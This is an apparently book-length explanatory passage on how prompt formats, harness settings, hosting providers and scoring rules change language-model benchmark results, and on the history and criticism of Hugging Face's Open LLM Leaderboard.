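These models are all old now, and practice has changed again. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, testers now usually run MMLU without examples and have the model write the letter at temperature zero. This is close to HELM's rule, but without the five examples that showed older models how to reply with a letter.

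### GPQA Diamond and recent models

Modern reasoning models are less sensitive to the prompt. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI compared how four libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and found that no two used the same setup.

| Library | Instruction | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | Ends with "Let's think step by step" | 0 for models behind an API |
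| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's code for its gpt-oss models | Give the letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the letter on the last line | 0.5 |

The libraries differ in their system messages as well. OpenAI's simple-evals changes the message according to the model under test.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, with no statistically significant difference among them. With 198 questions and a score of 77%, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and repeated runs with a single setup varied by about as much. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of prompt or temperature but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on this benchmark agreed with independent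 runs, which was often not true of MMLU in 2024.

The company hosting the model made a bigger difference. Many evaluators pay a provider to run large open models for them. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to several providers, and scores differed for every model it tested. Some providers returned empty or unfinished responses, and some cut responses off below their advertised length limit, which matters because gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on some of these questions. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

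Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider still returned an error after three retries. It doesn't do this in its normal benchmark work, so the differences are larger than a careful evaluator would publish. A hurried evaluator might publish them, though, particularly for new models, since providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. For open models in 2025, the main threat to comparability had moved outside the evaluation library, to problems such as providers cutting responses short, which sharing lm-eval's code can't fix.

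### What to check before comparing two scores

Two scores are comparable if the testers made the same choices, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter. A reader needs the following details for both scores.

| Detail | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Commit | The exact revision of the evaluation code, since the name "lm-eval" covers six years of changes |
| Task version | The number that the harness gives each task, which lets a reader see whether the task has changed |
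| Prompt | One complete prompt as the model received it, including any system message |
| Number of examples | How many, which ones, and whether a length limit cut any of them off |
| Chat template | Whether the tester applied one, and whose turn contains the worked answers |
| Engine | The program, its version and the batch size, or the provider and its limit on output length |
| Extraction rule | The stop strings, the filter, the metric, and the method of averaging |
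| Saved outputs | The model's response to every question, with the score it received |

Five MMLU examples and a long question can exceed an older model's input length limit, which is easy to overlook. The LLaMA implementer warned that Meta's code then cut text from the start of the prompt, so a model with a shorter limit received fewer examples. If the code cuts from the end instead, it removes the question.

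Users of the harness can supply most of these details with little effort. Its results file contains the task versions, which users should report according to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Since v0.4.2, the file has also recorded the software environment. The harness has options to print a sample prompt and to save every output, according to the *entry points* page of EleutherAI's documentation. Saving outputs is on by default for people who call the harness from their own Python code.

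If a report can include only one of these details, saved outputs are usually the best choice, because others can use them to check and redo the scoring. But rescoring can't recover text that the model was stopped from generating, which is why Hugging Face could not fix the DROP scores that way.

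## Whether any prompt format is neutral

Two teams that match on every setting in this list will get comparable scores, but those settings may suit one team's model better than the other's. In the harness, the setting most likely to favor one model is the format of multiple-choice questions, which determines whether the model sees the options and whether the program scores letters or full answers.

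### The same change helps one model and hurts another

Biderman and colleagues ran five base models through version 0.4.2 of the harness with no worked examples and no length normalization. They tested ARC-Challenge in the cloze and lettered formats, and MMLU in the hybrid and lettered formats. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 95% margins are under 3 points for ARC-Challenge and about 0.8 points for MMLU.

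| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, switching from cloze to letters adds almost 25 points to Mixtral's score and takes 11 from GPT-NeoX-20B's. Llama-2-7B hardly moves.

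Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt changes rankings as well as scores. Their table only weakly supports the claim about rankings. The five models finish in the same order in both MMLU columns, and on ARC-Challenge only GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B trade places, at scores no better than guessing. The gaps between models change far more than the order. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in the cloze format and by 29.6 points in the lettered format.

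When Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX-20B's outputs, they found that the model was failing at the lettered format. The cloze format avoids this problem, but it hides the options, so the model can't compare them. Some questions, such as those with a "none of the above" option, no longer make sense. Hiding the options hurts strong models most because they could have used them.

The counterfactual about the Pile, discussed earlier, rests on GPT-NeoX-20B's much larger drop on ARC-Easy, but MMLU comes close to a real version of it. GPT-NeoX-20B scores at chance on MMLU with letters and only about 3 points higher in the hybrid format. A team that judged the Pile by zero-shot MMLU alone, without the cloze results EleutherAI had from other benchmarks, might well have decided that the data was bad. Biderman and colleagues think this kind of error is much harder to guard against than deliberate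 tuning to a leaderboard's format. Running a second format before blaming the training data is a simple precaution.

### Which changes reorder a ranking

A few months earlier, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) had used the harness in *When Benchmarks are Targets* to find out which details matter. They tested 11 open models on MMLU under more than 20 variations and reported that some models moved by up to eight places in the rankings. The models all date from 2023, so the rankings themselves are out of date, but the experiments still show which kinds of changes disrupt them.

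The position of the correct answer had the clearest effect. Llama-2-7B scored 41.8% on the ordinary test, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. Even Yi-34B, the strongest model in the group, ranged from 66.2% to 78.1% depending on the position. A model that tends to choose A when unsure scores higher when A is correct and lower otherwise. The ordinary test spreads its correct answers over all four letters, so much of the effect cancels out. Llama-2-7B's average score across the four fixed positions was 39.1%, close to its ordinary result. Less of the effect would cancel out in a small benchmark with an uneven answer key.

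Shuffling the answer options also changed the models' ranking. Based on the accuracies in the paper, 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. But this experiment used only three subjects, or about 300 questions, because Alzahrani and colleagues had to check by hand that no option referred to another by its letter. Each score therefore has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and ten of the 11 models had scored between 29% and 42% before the shuffle, so chance could account for several of the swaps. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B had overfitted to the benchmark's usual style, but they could not check this without its training data.

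Changes to the wording, such as removing the subject's name from the instructions or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left the ranking almost intact, as did worked examples from the wrong subject. This fits the 2023 MMLU dispute, where the scoring rule mattered much more than the wording.

One of the paper's more alarming results, a drop in accuracy of 12 to 28 points when the correct answers to all five worked examples have the same letter, is probably a mistake. The baseline for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is 56.8%, which appears to be its score on all of MMLU, while the altered runs covered only three of its subjects. On those subjects, phi-2 scored 37.6% with no examples and between 37% and 42% with the same-letter examples, so there may have been no drop.

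Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid format, though they admit it isn't fully robust. In their tests, letters gave the highest accuracy but also the strongest preference for particular options. The cloze format removed that preference, since the model never sees the options, but accuracy was low. Hybrid scoring fell in between. The harness had just abandoned this format for MMLU. In the table above, which doesn't use the length normalization that Alzahrani and colleagues applied, hybrid scoring lowers Mistral-7B's score by 10 points and raises GPT-NeoX-20B's by 3.

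### A 58-point spread

The problem persists in newer models. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, a preprint from August 2026, Parupudi tested 12 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was run in 26 ways on the same 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. "Harness" in the title means the whole testing set-up, and Parupudi used purpose-written code rather than lm-eval.

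In 24 of the configurations, which combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options, the model saw the options and wrote its answer. The other two configurations used the cloze format with log-likelihoods per token. The prompts had no worked examples, and the model always wrote its most probable token.

| Prompt | Configurations | Model in first place | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
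| Letters, in two plain styles | 12 | gemma4-31b in all 12 | 81–89% |
| Letters, with a longer instruction | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74–75% |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60–63% |
| Cloze | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 61% |

The top model leads by only one question in one cloze row and three in the other, so chance could have decided the winner. The leads with digits and with plain letters are at least 91 questions, which is large enough to be reliable. Mixtral-8x7b ranks 11th of 12 in the reference configuration, which uses plain letters and the original order, but is level with the best model in the cloze format. Gemma4-31b ranks first in the reference configuration but falls to ninth and tenth in the cloze rows.

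With the same weights and the same questions, Gemma4-31b's accuracy ranged from 30.6% in its worst configuration to 88.6% in its best. This 58-point spread was the largest in the study. For mixtral-8x7b and llama3.1-8b, the spread was less than 19 points.

Parupudi also counted how many questions a model answers correctly under every variation of one kind of setting. The 12 models average 75% in the reference configuration. That falls to 60% across all six option orders, 40% across the four templates, and 31% across the reference and the two cloze prompts. Only 11% of answers are correct in all 26 configurations. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, ahead of the option order, which evaluators usually take care to keep fixed.

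Parupudi's experiment can't quite support that conclusion, because both configurations that score by log-likelihood also hide the options. None of the configurations shows lettered options and compares the letters' probabilities, which is how lm-eval has run MMLU since mid-2023. Biderman and colleagues used log-likelihoods throughout, and Mixtral still scored 25 points lower on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format, which hides the options and scores full answers, than with lettered options. Some of the effect that Parupudi attributes to scoring therefore probably comes from the cloze format.

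The way the program read answers also caused problems. Models could write at most eight tokens, and the program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong. The best available score fell from 88% to 63% with numbered options, probably because many replies didn't contain the expected digit rather than because the models knew less. The program also converted each reply to capitals before looking for a single letter from A to D, so it could count the article "a" as the answer A. Parupudi recorded how often replies were unreadable but left separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

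Real evaluators make mistakes like these, as the DROP episode showed, so the faults don't establish that any format is neutral. But they limit how far the 58-point figure applies elsewhere. Epoch AI found no significant difference when it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, where the model could reason at length before answering. Parupudi makes no claim about frontier models or tests of agents, where other choices matter more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing the agent harness shifted scores on a coding benchmark by up to 15 points.

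### The questions that separate two models

Parupudi's main addition to the earlier work is to break the results down by question. A question is robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. Parupudi then took each pair of adjacent models in the reference ranking and looked only at the questions that were robust for both.

On those questions, five of the 11 pairs of neighbouring models had identical results, four differed on a single question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. Fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbours. Parupudi infers that the data don't establish the order of neighbouring models, but denies that the models are equally capable.

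This result is less damning than it sounds, because the definition of robust is very strict. Each pair shared only 72 to 336 robust questions out of 3,679. A question counts against a tie only if one model gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times, which will rarely happen with models of similar ability.

The definition also counts questions as fragile when a model is only guessing. Suppose a model knows nothing and always picks the first option. Parupudi's six orders put each of the four options first at least once, so this model gets every question right in some configurations and wrong in others, and every question counts as fragile. Parupudi considers the objection that fragile questions are simply hard ones, and replies that a model would get hard questions wrong every time, which would make them robust. That reply fails for the model that always picks the first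 option. A gap made of fragile questions may reflect sensitivity to format, but it may also come from questions that one model knows and the other guesses.

The change of winner between letters and digits doesn't depend on this definition and is stronger evidence, as is the number of reversals. A typical configuration reverses about 29% of the 66 model pairs in the reference ranking.

The same breakdown is relevant to attempts to shorten benchmarks. Several methods keep the questions that discriminate best, meaning those that strong models tend to get right and weak models wrong. Parupudi found that these questions are also more fragile. The average question was fragile for 85% of the models, while the average among the 100 most discriminating questions was 96%. These methods discard questions that every model answers correctly in every format, because they can't separate models, even though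 such questions are among the most stable.

The correlation between discrimination and fragility is modest, at 0.28, and so is the practical effect. On the full set of questions, four models came first in at least one configuration. That number rose to an average of 5.1 with 100 random questions and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating, so most of the extra instability comes from using fewer questions. With only 12 models, many questions also tied on discrimination, and tie-breaks filled 64 of the 100 places. Truong and colleagues' adaptive testing for HELM selects questions by a different rule, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but question difficulties estimated under one format are worth checking under another.

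### Letting each model use its better format

In *OLMES*, the most developed reply, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) accept that no single format suits every model. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, which trains the open OLMo models, and their paper sets out a standard for running ten multiple-choice benchmarks on base models. They open with two sets of scores, both labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format, Llama-2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama-3-8B scored 60.2%, so the newer model seemed to bring no real improvement. Meta, which used the letter format, reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

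OLMES fixes the details that evaluators usually leave open:

- The prompt has exact wording for each benchmark, normally "Question:" and "Answer:", with a space before each letter so that tokenizers treat it the same way everywhere.
- Five worked examples, chosen by hand, cover the possible answers evenly.
- Each benchmark has one normalization rule for the cloze format.
- The evaluator runs both the cloze and the lettered format and reports the higher score.

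Gu and colleagues chose the normalization rules by comparing four options on 15 models. Mutual-information scoring did best on three benchmarks with unusual answer phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" where "Bathtub" would be more common. Dividing by characters was best or nearly best on most of the others. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters helped some models only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no", and OLMES uses raw scores there. Scores under the fixed rule were at most 1.1 points lower on average than under the best rule for each model, so the choice of normalization matters much less than the choice between cloze and letters.

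The last rule in the list matters most. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance when answering with letters but above chance in the cloze format. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 during training. On MMLU, the model scored at chance with letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, after which its score with letters overtook its cloze score. A developer who tracked only the score with letters would have seen no progress early in the run.

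Taking the higher score is fair to both weak and strong models, but it distorts comparisons when a model switches from one format to the other. In the OLMES results for ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B keeps its cloze score of 54.2% while Llama-2-13B switches to answering with letters and gets 67.3%, a gap of 13 points. On the leaderboard, which used the cloze format for both, the gap was 6 points, so perhaps half of the OLMES gap comes from the change of format. A training curve drawn by the same rule can turn sharply upward when the model learns to use letters, even if its knowledge is growing no faster than before. Publishing both scores, which the evaluator has already computed, would solve this.

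Picking the higher of two scores also adds a small upward bias when the scores are close. With 1,000 questions and two equally good formats, the bias is less than one percentage point.

OLMES leaves several decisions to convention. It uses the macro average for MMLU, while lm-eval weights subjects by size. It covers neither chat models nor written answers, and Gu and colleagues say that it does not include every plausible way of presenting a task. It makes scores easy to repeat only among people who adopt it. The institute's report on its next generation of models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), applies the rules in full, including the choice of the higher score. The format suffixes planned for version 0.5 of lm-eval would also make it easier for harness users to run both formats.

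### Reporting a range of prompts

Evaluators can report many scores instead of looking for a better single one. BigScience did this with its fork of the harness, and Parupudi recommends publishing the full range of a model's scores along with the share of questions it gets right every time. Evaluators can also vary the examples in few-shot prompts. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the lettered and cloze formats on 22 models and eight benchmarks, averages its few-shot results over five random draws of examples.

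Reporting a range of scores across reasonable prompts lets readers see when a small lead means nothing. If one model scores between 70% and 76% and another between 72% and 78%, a result from one prompt isn't enough to show which is better. Reporting the range also makes it harder for a developer to publish only the most flattering result.

Someone still has to decide which prompts belong in the set. Gemma4-31b won 16 of Parupudi's 26 configurations, but 18 of the 26 used letters. A grid with as many digit templates as letter templates would have given qwen3-14b many more wins, and either grid would be easy to defend. The share of questions a model answers correctly under every configuration also can only fall as the evaluator adds configurations. Two such figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grid, which again requires evaluators to agree on a standard.

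The best way to summarize a model's range of scores across prompts depends on how the model will be used. A company that will spend months refining one prompt should look at the best scores, while one whose customers will type whatever they like needs the average, and probably the low end as well. Testing more prompts costs more. Running 26 configurations is affordable when each answer takes one token, but few independent researchers could pay for 26 runs of a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

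### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

*Signal and Noise*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, focuses on the benchmark rather than the prompt. It defines signal as a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise as the random variation in a model's score from one training step to the next. If a benchmark spreads a group of models over 20 points and a model's score varies by 1 point between checkpoints, a 5-point difference is probably meaningful. If the spread is 4 points and the variation is 2, the benchmark is nearly useless for choosing between two training recipes.

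The study used 30 benchmarks and 465 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Small experiments led to more reliable decisions when the benchmark had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and less noise made larger models' scores easier to predict. The paper recommends replacing accuracy with a smoother measure such as perplexity, filtering out noisy tests, and averaging over several checkpoints. These rules are useful to a team in the middle of a training run, and they provide a reason other than popularity to choose one benchmark over another.

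Spread and noise don't settle the choice of format. In EleutherAI's experiment, the five models' scores span 55 points on the lettered version of ARC-Challenge and 19 on the cloze version. By that measure, the lettered version looks about three times as informative. Yet GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B score no better than guessing on it, while the cloze version shows that both have learned something. Low noise can also mislead, because a model that can't use letters will score about 25% at checkpoint after checkpoint, which looks like a reliable measurement.

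## Whether the Open LLM Leaderboard measured progress or steered it

For about two years, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran the harness on models that anyone could submit and ranked them in public. Hugging Face chose the benchmarks, prompts and scoring rules for thousands of open models. Scores on the leaderboard's tests rose quickly, probably both because open models became more capable and because their developers learned to do well on a handful of tests. It is hard to tell from the evidence how much each contributed.

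### How a model got its score

The leaderboard began as a tool for Hugging Face's reinforcement learning team, which wanted to compare its models with published ones but could not reproduce the published scores. The team evaluated some models by hand and posted the results. In Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 podcast interview, the lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier recalled that outside users took up the leaderboard very enthusiastically. After six weeks, the company asked her and the engineer Nathan Habib to turn it into an automatic service.

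To submit a model to the leaderboard, a developer uploaded it to Hugging Face's site and entered its name in a form. Hugging Face accepted only models that a stable version of its Transformers library supported, because it did not want to run strangers' code on its cluster. The model then waited in a queue until a machine was free to run a pinned version of the harness on it, with the same settings and kind of hardware for every model. Hugging Face published the scores and stored the model's outputs where anyone could read them.

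The leaderboard ran at the lowest priority on spare capacity in Hugging Face's research cluster, so any other job could interrupt an evaluation. Fourrier estimated that evaluating a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours and one with 70 billion about 20 hours, on a machine that would cost roughly $100 an hour to rent. Developers paid nothing for evaluations that would have cost about $200 for the smaller model and $2,000 for the larger one.

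Users had to wait for their models to be evaluated. Under version 1 the queue was first come, first served, and some users submitted many variants of a model at once. Version 2 let users vote on which models should go first, but this did not add capacity. When T145 asked about the backlog in January 2025, in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, the staff replied that the cluster was full.

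By mid-2024 Hugging Face had counted more than 2 million visitors to the leaderboard in ten months and about 300,000 monthly users. It had evaluated about 7,400 models on version 1. The final total, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, was over 11,000.

### The tests and the 2024 overhaul

Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, two members of the reinforcement learning team, picked the first tests from benchmarks that kept appearing in important papers. In mid-2023 the leaderboard displayed four tests, including MMLU. Hugging Face later asked users what was missing and added others. Version 1 came to include ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. It also included DROP for a few weeks, until people found faults in its scoring.

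Copying the papers' benchmarks made sense for a team that wanted to check their results, but it is a weaker basis for setting targets for thousands of developers. "The Benchmark Lottery" argues that a field ends up with its tests through this kind of copying.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and its announcement gave three main reasons. The old tests had become too easy, with models reaching human baselines on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions had appeared in instruction-tuning datasets. Some tests also had faults, such as errors in MMLU's answer key and in how the harness ended responses on GSM8K.

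Fourrier connected the first two reasons. Some of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong, so a person who knows the subject loses points on those questions. A model that scores above human experts may have learned to predict the errors, most likely from having seen the test.

The pinned version of the harness had also become a problem. It made the leaderboard's scores comparable with each other, but EleutherAI kept changing the harness, and people who installed a newer version got different results. Hugging Face worked with EleutherAI to add the leaderboard's new tasks to the main program. For a time, though, Hugging Face told users in its *Leaderboards documentation* to install the company's own fork to reproduce its scores, because EleutherAI had not yet merged all the changes.

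| Version 2 test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with up to ten options | 10%, by Hugging Face's assumption |
| GPQA | Answer science questions written by experts with PhDs | 25% |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and puzzles about objects and teams, each about 1,000 words long | 50%, 20% and 33% in its three parts |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve 1,324 of the hardest problems in a competition maths collection | About 0% |
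| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword | About 0% |
| BBH | Complete 23 difficult tasks in arithmetic, logic and language | Depends on the task |

The shortage of computing time shaped this list. Four of the six tests were multiple choice, and Fourrier told Latent Space that her team used so many partly because they needed little computing time. She said the team also cut MATH to its hardest level, partly because the full set would have taken several hours even for a small model. A developer would have learned little from any of these tests about whether a model could hold a long conversation or write a usable report.

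### What the rescaling did

Version 2 also changed how the tests combined into one number. Version 1 had averaged raw scores, although guessing earns 25% on one test and nothing on another. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the new rule, in which chance is the score a model would get by guessing:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Scores below chance become zero. For tests with several parts, Hugging Face rescaled each part before averaging them.

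The leaderboard normalized scores against chance, which turned Llama-2-7B's raw 18.61% on MMLU-Pro into the published 9.57. A user who got the raw figure thought they had failed to reproduce the result, but the script they posted in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* had set the chance score for MMLU-Pro to zero. The same user's IFEval score differed from the published one for another reason. IFEval can be marked by prompt, where the model has to follow every instruction in the prompt, or by single instruction. Llama-2-7B scored 18.48% by the first method and 31.89% by the second. Another user guessed that the leaderboard showed the average of the two, which is 25.19 and matches the published figure.

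Rescaling changes how much each test counts. An extra raw point is worth 2 points on a test with two options, 1.33 with four, 1.11 with ten, and 1 on a test with written answers. Rescaling can also reverse a ranking, as in an example from Hugging Face's announcement. Model A gets 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B gets 10% and 40%. A leads 26 to 25 on the raw average. The formula turns A's 52% into 4 and B's 40% into 0, so the averages become 2 for A and 5 for B. (The announcement gives slightly different rescaled scores, which don't follow from the formula, but the order is the same.) The new order is more sensible, since neither model did much better than guessing on the two-option test.

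The rule also has drawbacks. It magnifies chance errors by the same factor as real differences. On a two-option test with 250 questions, a model that guesses has a standard error of 3.2 raw points, or 6.3 after rescaling. And because Hugging Face set negative results to zero but kept positive ones, a guessing model would average about 2.5 points instead of zero.

In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out a further flaw in the 10% guessing score assumed for MMLU-Pro. Only 83% of its questions have ten options, and the rest have between three and nine. The staff agreed, but said they had kept the simple figure for consistency. If all the other questions had six options, guessing would earn 11.1%, and Llama-2-7B's score would fall from 9.57 to about 8.4. Every model would lose a similar amount, so the ranking would hardly change. ekurtic also offered to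 correct the calculation but learned that the code was private, which mattered more for a project built on reproducibility. The staff supplied a notebook to work from and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

### How a ranking could mislead developers

In 2023, SemiAnalysis, a firm that writes about chips and AI, made the best-known attack on the leaderboard, arguing that it was "actively hurting the open source movement" by encouraging people to make models that were useless in practice. One of the firm's writers complained that developers trained on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announced that they had matched GPT-4. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* quotes both remarks at length and responds to them.

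The charge has a plausible mechanism. Few small developers can afford to train a base model, but many can modify someone else's. Because the leaderboard scored models publicly for free, they could submit a modified model, check its score and try again. Even without cheating, picking the best of many attempts inflates the score. ARC-Challenge has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so if a developer submitted 20 equally good variants with independent errors, the best would score about 2.6 points above its true level. Real variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the models at the top of a crowded ranking are still the most likely to have benefited from luck.

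Matching the test's format could raise scores much more. Fourrier's team saw MMLU scores vary by as much as 30 points when it changed the prompt's layout. That gave developers a strong reason to train on the leaderboard's layout, and Biderman and colleagues report that some did, down to the separators in the version of the harness that Hugging Face used. Such training may add no knowledge, and a model could lose part of its advantage when the harness changes a line break.

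Merging models took even fewer resources, because a developer combines the models' weights, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training data. Hugging Face found that some models at the top of version 1 had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. Its *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to score higher than they actually perform. If a model had been trained on test questions, models built from it could also score higher without their developers knowing why, and after 20 rounds this would be hard for anyone to check.

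Fourrier said that a high rank had also helped some start-ups raise funding, and that they occasionally wrote to thank her team. This shows that investors took the ranking seriously and that developers had reason to as well, though it isn't evidence that any of the start-ups gamed the tests.

The tests may have mattered most to developers who never tried to game them. A newcomer with a 7-billion-parameter model had one free, respected measure of whether the latest change had helped. When Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, asked makers of open models what people used the models for, one common answer was role-playing, which the leaderboard didn't test. A developer who improved a model's role-playing but lost two points on HellaSwag would have dropped in the ranking.

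### What rank changes can show

If developers had tuned their models to version 1 of the leaderboard, those models should have fallen in the rankings when the tests changed. Latent Space reports that some models shifted by as many as 50 places and calls overfitting or contamination the most likely reason. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article on the same overhaul, puts the largest shift at 59 places.

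These figures alone are not enough to support that explanation, because Hugging Face changed the tests, the averaging method, and the handling of chat models all at once. A model that was good at common sense and bad at competition maths would have fallen even without cheating. Hugging Face also named five models from the old top ten whose positions were relatively stable, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA correlated reasonably well with those on the old MMLU, which would be unlikely if the old MMLU scores had been mostly the result of cheating.

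The maths scores looked more suspicious. Scores on the new MATH test generally followed those on GSM8K, but some models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on MATH. Contamination is an obvious explanation, because GSM8K questions had leaked into training sets. Several other models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K because the harness cut off their answers, but did respectably on MATH.

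The MATH scores were also wrong. The leaderboard required each solution to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The worked examples in the prompt showed this sentence, but many models ended differently, often by putting the answer in a box using LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics. The grading program then found no answer and marked the solution wrong. It also failed to grade some correctly placed answers, because it could not match 1/3 with 0.333333 or read an interval, a matrix or a percentage.

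In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the answer checker for one of the leaderboard's six tests and rescored all 3,751 models, without changing the models or the questions. On that test, models were credited with 61 more correct answers on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The overall top four stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

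A jump of 200 places means less in a list of thousands than in a short one, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier change of 59. But it shows that a change in rank reveals little about its cause. Some models that did well on GSM8K and failed on MATH may have been contaminated. Others may have solved the MATH problems but written the last line in a format the scorer didn't recognize.

Faulty scores could also have misdirected training. When version 2 appeared, Hugging Face noticed that some chat models did much worse on MATH than their base models, and inferred that chat training might be harming their maths by making them too wordy. A developer could have reduced or changed the chat training in response. But some of the gap may have arisen because chat models, which have learned their own style of answering, were less likely than base models to copy the required sentence from the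 worked examples.

### Contamination and human preference

People discussed contamination with more confidence than the direct evidence supported. Hugging Face identified two affected tests and how the questions had reached the models, which makes the general claim credible, but it did not publish a count of contaminated models or an estimate of how many points they had gained. One way to estimate the gain is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and check whether a model does worse on them than on the originals. Lambert suggests another in Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, written while he worked at Hugging Face. A model tends to give an unusually high probability to a passage it has trained on, and anyone can check that probability if the weights are open. He thought few developers contaminated their models knowingly, because nobody can check every page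 of a training set collected from the web.

In practice the leaderboard relied on its users to plot MMLU scores against model size and report outliers. Hugging Face added "Flagged" to the names of suspect models and advised readers to ignore them. Looking for outliers would catch a small model with an implausibly high score, but would probably miss one that had gained three points from leaked questions, which was enough to affect its ranking.

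In version 2, the leaderboard's maintainers tried to limit future leaks. Users can download GPQA only after opening an account and accepting its conditions, which stops the programs that collect web pages for training. But as Fourrier admitted, anyone can open an account and read the answers.

Agreement with human judgments would suggest that the tests still measured something useful. Hugging Face reports that MMLU-Pro and BBH correlate well with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and Lambert had seen a correlation between the Arena and version 1, but neither gives a figure. The Arena also covered far fewer models, so agreement there doesn't show that scores were meaningful for the thousands of merged and fine-tuned variants that critics worried about most. Large, well-trained models also tend to do better on nearly any test, which alone will produce a correlation.

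People's votes are also a biased check. Fourrier cited research showing that people often prefer answers that agree with them, and favour an assertive wrong answer over a hesitant right one. If a model did badly on GPQA and well in the Arena, its GPQA score could still be accurate.

Over the leaderboard's first year, Hugging Face saw smaller models reach scores that had once required much larger ones. Much of this progress was probably genuine, since developers were training on more and better data. But the scores come from the version 1 tests, which Hugging Face retired because of saturation and contamination, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

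### Lambert's defence

Lambert had helped build the leaderboard and admitted his bias. His main argument in Interconnects is that critics had misunderstood who used it. In his account, companies that train their own base models and curious onlookers only kept an eye on it. The people who relied on it were independent practitioners, companies with small AI teams, and companies with no AI department that wanted to experiment. He doubted that it seriously misled any of them. The more practical ones looked for a good base model to fine-tune, and could ignore the many chat variants competing for a fraction of a point.

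These users mostly used the ranking to find models. Hugging Face hosted a huge number, and a good one from an unknown developer might have almost no downloads. Without an independent score, only well-known developers would have attracted attention. A start-up could not easily have paid to test its own models, let alone all its competitors' models in the same way.

Lambert blamed exaggerated claims on the companies that made them rather than on the leaderboard. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, for example, had promoted Falcon-180B on the strength of its leaderboard position. He thought it was a good model for other reasons, such as its conversational ability, which the leaderboard didn't measure. He argued that experts know a small win on benchmarks probably means something, but also know that judging what a base model is good for takes much broader testing.

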